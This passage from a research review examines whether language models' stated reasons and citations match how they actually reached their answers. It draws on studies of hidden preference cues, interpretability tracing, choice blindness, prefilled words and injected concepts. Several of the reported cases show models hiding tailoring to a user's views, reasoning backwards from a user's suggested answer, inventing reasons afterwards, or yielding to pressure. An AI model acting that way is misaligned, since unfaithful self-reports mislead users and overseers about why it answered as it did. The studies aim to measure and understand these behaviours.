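Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but a retrieval-grounded system gets much of its input from searches and other tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the same text showing that the user was liberal or conservative appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

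When an answer took the user's side, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, the reasoning did so less often when the information came through a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). It also recorded the decision less often when models had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when they received a summary.

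Gema and colleagues then instructed the models to attribute relevant information to its source. The instruction narrowed the gap between the two routes in seven of the 15 models, in some cases only because the models became less open about information in the user's message.

Some of the answers may have taken the user's side by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model took a firm position without the cue. They studied preferences rather than facts, so the findings don't show how often a model fails to mention a passage that gave it a date or a name. But the findings are a reason for caution when asking a search system which of its results influenced an answer.

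### Adding 36 and 59

Hint tests compare a model's answers with and without a hint, but they don't show how the network uses it. Anthropic examined a model's internal steps in an arithmetic experiment. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but the network had combined an estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit.

The estimate put the sum near 92. The last digit came from something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Claude's explanation was partly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9 that it mentioned adding. But it described a carrying step that the researchers didn't find, and it left out the estimate.

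The same part of the table also helps the model write references. A journal's volume number plus the year before the journal was founded often gives an article's year of publication. This part was active when the model predicted the year of an article in *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced it with the part for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model can therefore produce a correct year by addition without a reader being able to tell.

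In another example, Claude had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4, but internally it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the cosine Claude gave changed to match. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 64, Claude found 8 whatever the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Claude wrote its reasoning before its answer, but it had worked out that reasoning from the answer the user suggested.

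These are a few examples from one older model. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that understanding the results takes hours of work. The model may have taken other steps that the researchers couldn't see.

### Explaining an answer that somebody supplied

Developers often give a model a question and its correct answer and ask it to explain why the answer is correct. They use the explanations to train or evaluate other models. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a 2026 study, tested this practice on two sets of questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The questions require several facts to answer, and people had already written out the right steps for them.

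The models' explanations often didn't match those steps, even for questions the same model had answered correctly on its own. They commonly left out key facts or included faulty or irrelevant lines of reasoning. Supplying the supporting evidence helped substantially on HotpotQA, but less, and less consistently, on MuSiQue.

The procedure resembles post hoc citation, since the model has to find support for an answer that is already fixed. The result suggests that a model that can answer a question can't always justify the answer. But it is little evidence about faithfulness, because the model was given the answer and its explanation couldn't describe how it had reached it. The explanation might also differ from the reference steps and still be valid.

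In a smaller study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked models to explain their own mistakes. Six models were given three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked to match each one to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal. DeepSeek V4 got only 23% of the matches right, worse than the 33% expected from guessing, although its average confidence was 88%. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right.

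After revealing the ages, Lee asked the models what had led to their choices. One model, the least accurate and most confident of the six, cited its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. Lee reasonably concludes that an articulate diagnosis afterwards doesn't indicate good judgment. But the diagnosis may well have been correct, because associating formal writing with adults would produce these mistakes. The sessions were independent, so the model couldn't apply an explanation from one session in another.

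### Explanations that help to predict other answers

An explanation that names the real reasons for a decision should help people predict similar decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. For example, a model might read a description of a patient, decide whether the patient had heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient who differed in one or two details, such as age. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it.

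The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they have corrected a third of the wrong predictions, so the gain is 33% (0.10 / 0.30). Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the errors. In absolute terms, the explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

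Any sensible explanation could provide some of this benefit, since Nisbett and Bellows found that outsiders can often guess the reasons people give. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Models explained | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
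| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations were more useful than other models' explanations. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But other models' explanations produced about nine tenths as much gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from information that another model could infer from the question and the answer.

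Even the remaining advantage may not require privileged knowledge. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out that a model may predict its own behavior better than a very different model can simply because it is most similar to itself. They compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random values they started training with. They measured which of two sentences each model gave a higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English.

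Song and colleagues tested whether a model's replies match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model, as they should if the model has special access to its own. They found no such advantage. Their experiments concerned grammar and word prediction, not reasons for decisions, so they don't refute Mayne and colleagues. But the outside explanations in Mayne and colleagues' test all came from models in other families, and a closely related model might have done as well as the model itself.

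Explanations can also mislead. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five models making predictions got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car kill the men, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men.

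That case looks like a hidden preference about gender, but embarrassing reasons don't explain most of the misleading cases. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading if the second person differed from the first in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had no clear effect. The usefulness of explanations varied by subject, from an average gain of 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

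### Changing the model's own answer

Another way to test a model's explanation is to ask the model what would have changed its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify texts such as film reviews as positive or negative. They then asked each model to edit the text as little as possible so that its classification would change, and had it classify the edited version. They counted the edit as faithful if the classification changed.

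The share of faithful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, across two model families ranging from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Larger models also more often edited words that people had marked as evidence for the verdict.

This may partly reflect general skill. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would reverse almost any competent reader's verdict on a review, so a model that understands reviews can succeed without understanding itself. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that an explanation can become less faithful even as it becomes more convincing. When they told the models to identify the key words before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, but changed the verdict less often.

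### Reporting preferences learned in training

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences that nobody could guess from common sense. Their method was much like the one Morris and colleagues had used to study people's choices between homes. For each of 100 imaginary characters, Plunkett's team drew random weights between −100 and 100 for five features of a product. One character, Macbeth, chose between flats and might prefer low ceilings to high ones. The team then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

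The models then made new choices, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models were actually using. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such choices and report how heavily they weighed each feature. The models couldn't see their earlier choices in these sessions, so they couldn't infer the weights from them.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
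|---|---:|---:|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were nearly unrelated to the trained models' choices, so common sense can't explain the result. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also made the models better at reporting preferences they had before the experiment.

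This is the best evidence that a model's reports can contain information about its own decisions. It is less clear how the model gets that information. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught the model both to choose low ceilings and to describe Macbeth as someone who prefers them, without either depending on the other. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect.

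### Why both sets of results can be true

The experiments test three different properties of an explanation.

| Test | An explanation passes if | It can pass and still |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | It mentions the hint that changed the answer | Misdescribe how the model used the hint |
| Prediction | It helps an observer predict similar answers | Leave out a hint that appears only in the original question |
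| Internal tracing | It matches the steps found in the network | Leave out steps that the researchers couldn't detect |

Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease and cites the patient's age and chest pain, but would not have given that diagnosis without a tag in the prompt that named it. The explanation fails the hint test because it omits the tag. It may still help an observer predict the model's diagnoses of other patients, because the model does consider age and chest pain, and those patients' descriptions contain no tag.

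Claude's account of addition fails in a different way. Carrying the 1 gives 95 and correctly predicts Claude's answers to other simple sums, but it isn't how Claude added the numbers. Plunkett and colleagues' models could report how much ceiling height mattered to a choice without describing any of the calculations behind it.

The tests also use different kinds of influence. In hint experiments, researchers add something that affects the answer but would be a poor reason for it, such as a stray tag. Mayne and colleagues mostly varied features that any reasonable explanation would mention. An explanation built from plausible reasons will therefore do well on their tests and badly in hint experiments, whether or not the model has any access to its own processes.

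The hint test is the closest match for citations, because the question is whether a particular piece of the input affected the answer. A user can ask a system whether it took a sentence from a certain passage, but the reply is another explanation written after the answer. The reply may be right, but removing or editing the passage is a better test.

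## Do models defend choices they did not make?

Developers train many chatbots on human preferences. Annotators pick the better of two AI answers, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the one they picked. Sometimes another language model judges the answers instead. Wu (2026) ran choice blindness experiments on both kinds of judge in *Aligning to Illusions*.

### Annotators who explained the wrong answer

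Wu recruited 50 people online and had each compare 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants a single answer on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked why. Four times per person, Wu showed the answer they had rejected.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 switches, leaving 91% unreported, close to the 87% in the original experiment with faces. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. Wu then had language models classify each explanation by the answer it described, and checked the results by hand.

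| What the explanation did | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the answer the person had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Was too vague to match to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Only 42 explanations clearly defended the rejected answer. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer stating that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

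Wu interprets the 69 explanations of the original choice as a sign that people noticed the switch without saying so. Some may have, but people who wrote from memory without rereading the page would have produced the same explanations. When answers to a final questionnaire are included, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches. Nine people who had never objected described the switches in that questionnaire, so some participants had noticed but stayed silent, as in the pupil experiments.

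An ordinary annotation platform records the first choice, which nobody tampered with here, and this weakens Wu's argument that annotators who don't object corrupt the training data. A more worrying result is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many of the choices must have been close, which may also explain why people were so willing to defend the answer they hadn't chosen.

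### Telling a model that it preferred the other answer

Wu tested 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, by lying to them about their choices. Each model chose one answer from each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. Wu then wrote "Great, so you preferred", named the rejected answer and asked what made it stronger. The model's first reply stayed in its input.

Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false statements. In the remaining case, it had called response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for answering the user's request directly and criticized B.

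A model can catch a false statement about its choice by rereading its first reply, so a low acceptance rate is little evidence of self-knowledge. Wu therefore repeated the test with a first reply that gave the choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but the rate rose significantly in only four of the 15 models and fell in one. Six models still caught nearly every false statement. In the abstract, Wu nevertheless presents the large increase as the general pattern, writing that removing the reasoning causes "blindness to surge from near-zero to over 50%".

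Even in this version, the model's choice was in its input, so a model that accepted the false statement had the information it needed to correct it. It may have given more weight to the user's latest message, or gone along with a request to praise an answer. Wu also reports that models accepted the statement more often when their original preference was weak, which Wu defined as differing from the human annotators' choice. That definition doesn't measure how strongly the model preferred one answer.

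Models gave in to open pressure far more often than they accepted a false statement. In the pressure condition, the user correctly named the model's choice, called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across 13 models. Wu excluded two other models because a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false statement. Giving in to pressure isn't choice blindness, because the message correctly states what the model chose. People also often disagree about which answer in these pairs is better, so the result doesn't show that models would abandon a well-founded judgment as easily.

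### Models favour answers they can see are theirs

Seeing its own earlier answer can also make a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". In another version, they told the model that the first answer came from a different model.

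| Supposed source of the first answer | Changed when the answer was hidden | Changed when the answer was visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model itself | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The model was much less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer, even though seeing it added no new information about the city. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect disappeared when the researchers credited the answer to another model, so the model was not just copying whatever answer it saw. GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured their own answers when they could see them.

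In another version, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers. It therefore kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time when the transcript presented that answer as its own. These figures average over trials with different advice. Gemma answered only with a letter, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have defended the mistake.

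The same model also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden and the advice contradicted that answer, its confidence changed 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, would justify. This fits Wu's finding that models give way under pressure. A model can be too reluctant or too willing to change its answer, depending on what its input contains.

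### Changing words as the model writes

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) used software to replace "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", each time a model wrote it in an answer. The model then continued from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 open models on 100 simple questions, each with 101 different replacements.

Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of the replies became incoherent or fixated on the substituted word. Models remarked that a word was out of place in between 1% and 46% of replies, but stated that one had been substituted in fewer than 0.1%. In some replies, they gave a false explanation instead. When asked how many days there are in a week, Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly, followed this with "Rowboat", and then apologised, saying it had meant to write "That's all!" Gemma 3 27B explained a stray "scarf" with "I was trying to be playful", and in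 other replies models blamed a typing error in the user's question.

Cetoli also measured surprisal, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word it wrote. Average surprisal rose after the switches in all 19 models. This shows only that the text had become strange, because a stray "scarf" makes the next words harder to predict whether the model or someone else put it there. Cetoli reads too much into the rise by taking it to mean that every model registered the tampering internally, even when its reply didn't mention it.

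Nobody had told the models that tampering was possible, and stray words usually come from mistakes or jokes. Their explanations were wrong but plausible, like the guesses Nisbett and Wilson describe in people.

### Putting a word in the model's mouth

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model checks its words against its own earlier internal activity. Lindsey gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", a technique called prefilling. The next message asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

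Lindsey then tried to make Claude accept the word. A model represents a concept as a pattern of internal activity, and Lindsey estimated the pattern for bread by subtraction:

pattern for "bread" = activity after "Tell me about bread" − average activity after the same request about other words

Lindsey ran the conversation again and added this pattern to Claude's activity while it processed the original sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude then often claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason for thinking of the word. In one example, it began such an explanation but backed away from it because it sounded odd.

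The full experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word. Lindsey inserted the matching concept, an unrelated concept, or nothing, and counted how often Claude called the word an accident. The matching concept reduced these denials, but only when Lindsey inserted it within a certain range of layers, and the effect was largest slightly past the middle of the network. Inserting it while Claude processed the later question about whether the word was an accident had no similar effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, though many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

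Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activity, including its prediction of what it was about to say, when it judges whether a word was its own. If so, Claude was not relying only on the transcript, which was the same with and without the insertion. But the inserted pattern may instead have changed what the sentence seemed to be about, making "bread" a natural response. Lindsey checked that Claude could still copy out the sentence correctly, which shows that the insertion hadn't overwritten the words, though it could still have changed how the model interpreted them.

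On either reading, Claude's reason was false, since the word was there only because Lindsey had planted it. This is the closest match to the experiments with faces. The large difference is that Claude normally rejected the planted word, and accepted it more readily only after a researcher had altered its internal activity.

Models can also look for prefilled text when warned about it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), which argues that models trained as assistants recognise their own writing, includes a test of this. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is told that researchers may have written the start of its reply, then asked whether they did. The instructions suggest checking for sudden changes of style, so the model could answer correctly in the same way an outside reader would.

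### Detecting that something is wrong

In another experiment, Lindsey told Claude that researchers might insert a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the insertion and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. Several 2026 studies examine this result and help show what a model's reports about its internal activity are based on, though they don't test prefilled words.

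In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an insertion in 3.6% to 53.9% of its usable replies but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses came sooner, about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took up to 43 words on average.

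Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is, and then guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves.

Even the detection is less reliable than it looks. At many layers, an insertion made Qwen just as likely to report that another model had received one as to report that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At some layers, Qwen still answered "yes" more often to the real question, and Lederman and Mahowald base their conclusion on those layers.

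Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, dispute that such answers show any awareness of an intervention. Lindsey's experiment had only normal trials and trials with an insertion, so a model that noticed anything odd would have passed. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change made directly to its internal activity. Four open models often reported an insertion in these trials too, even though they had been told to distinguish an insertion from the effect of the prompt. The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, which might have done better.

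A model can also deny that a concept was inserted into its internal activity while that activity still shows signs of the insertion. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) inserted a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, and removed it before asking the model about the insertion. The insertion raised the probability of a "yes" answer only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The paper then used the logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer into a prediction of the next word. Near layer 60 of 64, the prediction leaned strongly towards "yes", but the last few layers weakened this leaning.

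When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an insertion, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only to 0.8%. The model could also pick the inserted concept from a list of nine far more often than chance. This seems to conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's finding, but they reply that an insertion can make a word more likely without the model recognising that anyone inserted it.

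The results also depend heavily on the model and the prompt. The same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. In some conditions, inserting a concept changed Qwen's answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, more than it changed its answers about the insertion. It seems safe to conclude that a model's "no" doesn't prove that the insertion left no trace.

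### Reporting a choice that was never fixed

In all these experiments, the model had a real choice or a real word to report. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested models that had neither. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". After more questions, Shkolnikov asked which option they had chosen.

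Suppose a model answers "3" in one run and "7" in another, and the text before the final question was the same both times. A language model's internal state depends only on its parameters and the text so far, so its state before the question was also the same and can't have contained a secret 3 in one run and a secret 7 in the other. The answers differed because the software picked each one at random according to the model's probabilities. The models' answers were indeed spread across the ten options.

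Shkolnikov then changed what was in the input before asking the question.

| What the input contained | What the model later reported |
|---|---|
| An instruction to choose secretly | Answers spread over all ten options |
| A statement that its secret choice was option 8 | Option 8, with about 99.9% probability |
| A choice it had already made by random selection | The same choice, in about 99% of cases |

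The models could therefore keep a secret choice when they had one, but when they had none, they still named an option as though they had chosen it earlier. Their answers changed when the question was repeated, which other researchers had interpreted as a hidden belief drifting over time. This drift almost vanished when the input fixed the choice.

The models' explanations followed the same pattern. When only a random draw had determined the option, the model still gave reasons for it. When the input supplied both a choice and a reason, such as that the option was an even number, the model repeated that reason.

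The argument applies to choices that leave no trace in the text. A model that writes private reasoning before it answers can record its choice there and report it later, as long as that reasoning stays in its input.

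## How far does the comparison with human confabulation hold?

A model that names a secret choice it never made resembles patients with memory disorders who describe days at work that never happened. Hirstein's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on confabulation, begins with one of these patients. How much the model and the patients have in common depends on what confabulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

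### What counts as confabulation

In the early 1900s, German neurologists used the word "confabulation" for the false memories that their amnesic patients reported. Doctors later extended it to patients who deny that they are paralysed or blind, and to split-brain patients. The older definition, a false report about a memory, does not fit all these cases, and Hirstein finds fault with each part of it. Some patients confabulate by pointing or drawing rather than reporting anything. Even patients with memory disorders often invent an answer on the spot, without drawing on any memory. And a patient who names the wrong day four times, then happens to name the right one, is probably still confabulating.

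The patient who correctly says it is Tuesday is the most relevant case for citations, because a page can name Berlin as the German capital and still have played no part in the model's answer. A definition of confabulation that required falsehood would exclude every such citation.

Hirstein's own definition drops that requirement. A person confabulates if they

1. make a claim,
2. believe it,
3. have poor grounds for it,
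4. don't know that the grounds are poor,
5. should know that they are, and
6. are confident about the claim.

This list is based on a broader version of the theory that memory patients confabulate because they fail to check their memories. Hirstein applies the theory to perception as well. In his account, one fault produces a bad answer, and a second stops the brain's checking system from rejecting it.

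Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, is more interested in healthy people explaining their choices. In Bortolotti's view, a person confabulates only if they don't know some of the main causes of their choice and make a claim about those causes without good grounds. Bortolotti illustrates this with imaginary shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study. Roberto picks the rightmost stockings because of their position but says they were the brightest, so he confabulates. Sylvia picks the same pair because it looks brightest to her. She is wrong about the stockings, which are identical, but right about her reason, so she does not confabulate.

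Freya chooses between nightgowns that differ, but she also picks by position without realising it. She says that hers was the softest, and she is right. On Bortolotti's account she still confabulates, because softness had nothing to do with her choice. Her case is the closest human one to a correct but post-rationalized citation, in which the page supports the sentence but the model did not use it to write the sentence.

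### Testing a citation against the conditions

The comparison with Freya works only if a citation marker means that the sentence came from the cited page, as Khan and Bhuyan interpret it. If the marker means only that the page supports the sentence, a correct citation implies nothing false. The table applies Hirstein's conditions using Khan and Bhuyan's interpretation.

| Condition | Freya | A model that cites a page because it fits a remembered answer |
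|---|---|---|
| Makes the claim | Yes | Yes |
| Believes it | Yes | Unknown |
| Has poor grounds for it | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't know that the grounds are poor | Yes | Probably, unless it tracks its sources |
| Should know | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Is confident | Probably | The marker expresses no doubt |

Confabulation differs from lying in that the speaker believes the claim, and belief is the hardest condition to test in a model. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, proposes applying such words based on what a system measurably does, without claiming anything about inner experience. On that approach, a model that believed its sentence came from page 1 would name page 1 when asked for the source and predict that changing the page would change the sentence. The planting test measures neither response, so its results are compatible with a false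 belief about the source or with no belief at all.

Chacón Sartori calls models' explanations a "structural analog of confabulation" and measured how often they fail. In one task, a model adjusted the settings used to compile computer programs and explained why each change would help. Its changes succeeded 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. For one program, it predicted fewer failed lookups in the processor's fast memory. The program ran slightly faster, but the rate of failed lookups hardly changed. In a second task, training neural networks, the explanations matched 90% of the time and the changes succeeded 60% of the time. Evidently, a model can be better at either choosing changes or explaining them, depending on the task. But these explanations predicted effects on a program or network, so they don't show whether the model could accurately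 report why it had chosen a change.

Hirstein's condition that the speaker "should know" means that a properly working brain would have rejected the claim, so it fits patients best. Bortolotti and Cox (2009), in *'Faultless' ignorance*, argue that definitions based on knowledge and evidence don't give sufficient conditions for confabulation. In an online discussion, *Confabulatory explanations*, Bortolotti adds that they apply the principle that "ought" implies "can" to Hirstein's definition, so nobody is at fault for not knowing what they had no way to know. Freya could not have noticed the effect of position by looking inward, and her brain is healthy. An ordinary language model keeps no log of which passage supplied which word, so no part of it has broken down when it cites the wrong source. If the condition applies to anyone in the model's case, it applies to the developer who presents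 the citation marker as showing where the text came from.

Bortolotti also describes confabulation as filling a gap in knowledge with something plausible. A model has such a gap whenever it must give a citation for a sentence whose source it can't identify. People are more likely to fill gaps under pressure. Hirstein mentions that psychologists can produce false memories in healthy people by pressing them for an answer after they have admitted that they don't remember. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt similarly required exactly one citation per sentence, which left their models no way to mark a sentence as coming from memory. That rule may explain why some citations moved to planted words. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with a marker that means "from memory".

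Bortolotti argues that confabulation also has benefits. Someone who can give reasons feels like a competent person who acts for reasons, and people who feel this way tend to persist and plan better. Giving a reason also lets other people challenge it, whereas saying "I chose at random" ends the conversation. There is no evidence that a model gains anything like the first benefit from citing. Its readers can gain the second, because even a post hoc citation gives them a page to check. But this helps only if someone checks the page, and participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment did so for only about 10% of answers.

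### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"?

Most AI researchers call a model's false statements hallucinations. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the word ordinarily refers to perceptual experiences. But a model that invents a reference hasn't misperceived anything. "Confabulation" avoids that problem but implies sincere belief and, in its clinical use, damaged memory. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", though that word often suggests intent.

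Some researchers keep "hallucination" as the general term and use "confabulation" for one kind. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick each word. They detected such answers by asking a model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely the answers were spread across the groups. A model that has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time does not confabulate in this sense.

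Kim and colleagues define confabulation almost the opposite way. They ask a model the same question in many wordings and with different settings. If the model's first answer is wrong but it answers any version correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If the model answers every version wrongly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation, on the theory that the model lacks the fact or can't retrieve it. About ten rewordings are enough to make the labels fairly stable.

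| Answers to the same question | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vary, and some are right | The wrong ones are confabulations | Semantic illusion |
| Vary, and all are wrong | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer every time | Not confabulation | Confabulation |

Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford is an author of both papers, so even one researcher's work does not use the word consistently. Researchers don't agree on what "hallucination" means either. Kim and colleagues examined 91 conference papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own paper had.

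Both technical definitions apply only to wrong answers. A model that always answers "Berlin" and cites a page that agrees is not confabulating under either definition, even if it took nothing from the page, though it might be under Bortolotti's. A low rate of confabulation in the technical sense is therefore not evidence that a system's citations are faithful.

### What the experiments have in common

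Researchers have used the same terms to describe several experiments on people and on models, but the experiments change different things and leave different records of what happened before.

| Experiment | What the researchers change | What remains of the original | What counts as noticing | What the result can prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched photographs | The face the person is holding | The person's memory | Saying that something is wrong | That a stated reason did not cause the choice |
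| Altered political survey | The person's written answers | The person's memory | Correcting an answer | That people will defend views they did not report |
| False statement to a model | What the user says the model preferred | The model's first reply, in its input | Rejecting the statement | Whether the model trusts its own text over the user's |
| Prefilled word | A word in the model's reply, and sometimes its internal activity | The model's other internal activity | Calling the word an accident | That internal activity affects which words it accepts as its own |
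| Planting test | The words in an unrelated passage | The passage first cited | Nothing, since nobody asks | That a citation can follow matching words |

The planting test differs from the other experiments because the model makes a new citation instead of defending an old one. A test closer to the switched photographs would let a model finish a cited answer, secretly change "[1]" to "[2]", and ask the model why it had cited document 2. If it justified the citation with something found only in document 2, its explanation would be false in the same way as the remark about dark hair.

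Even then, the comparison would be uneven, because a model can usually reread its earlier text, which is more like checking notes than remembering. People in the photograph experiment had no notes, and those in the Swedish survey had notes that the experimenter had forged. The nearest equivalent test for a model is therefore to alter its transcript, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma's answers about even numbers.

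Researchers can also edit a model's internal activity, which they can't do nearly as precisely in people. Hirstein describes a rough medical parallel, in which a patient's arm moves because doctors have stimulated her brain. When they ask why it moved, she says she felt like stretching. Like Claude explaining why it had thought of "bread", she gives an ordinary reason for something that somebody else caused. But the doctors can't insert the thought of bread into her brain, or run the same moment again without the stimulation. Researchers can do both with a model, so they can sometimes establish what caused a single citation, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do for an individual shopper's choice.

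This difference affects how much we should expect of models. Barez and colleagues argue that it is fair to demand that a model's explanations match its internal workings, even though people rationalise too. They reason that we can check people's accounts in important matters against documents and licences, that training can teach a model to hide its aims in a way that people don't normally learn, and that we may inspect a model's workings but not a person's private thoughts. The point about inspection is the strongest in principle, but tracing a short prompt currently takes hours of work. The point about documents is weaker for citations than for other explanations, because a citation already gives the reader a document to check, though the reader can check only whether it supports the claim.

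### How people cite

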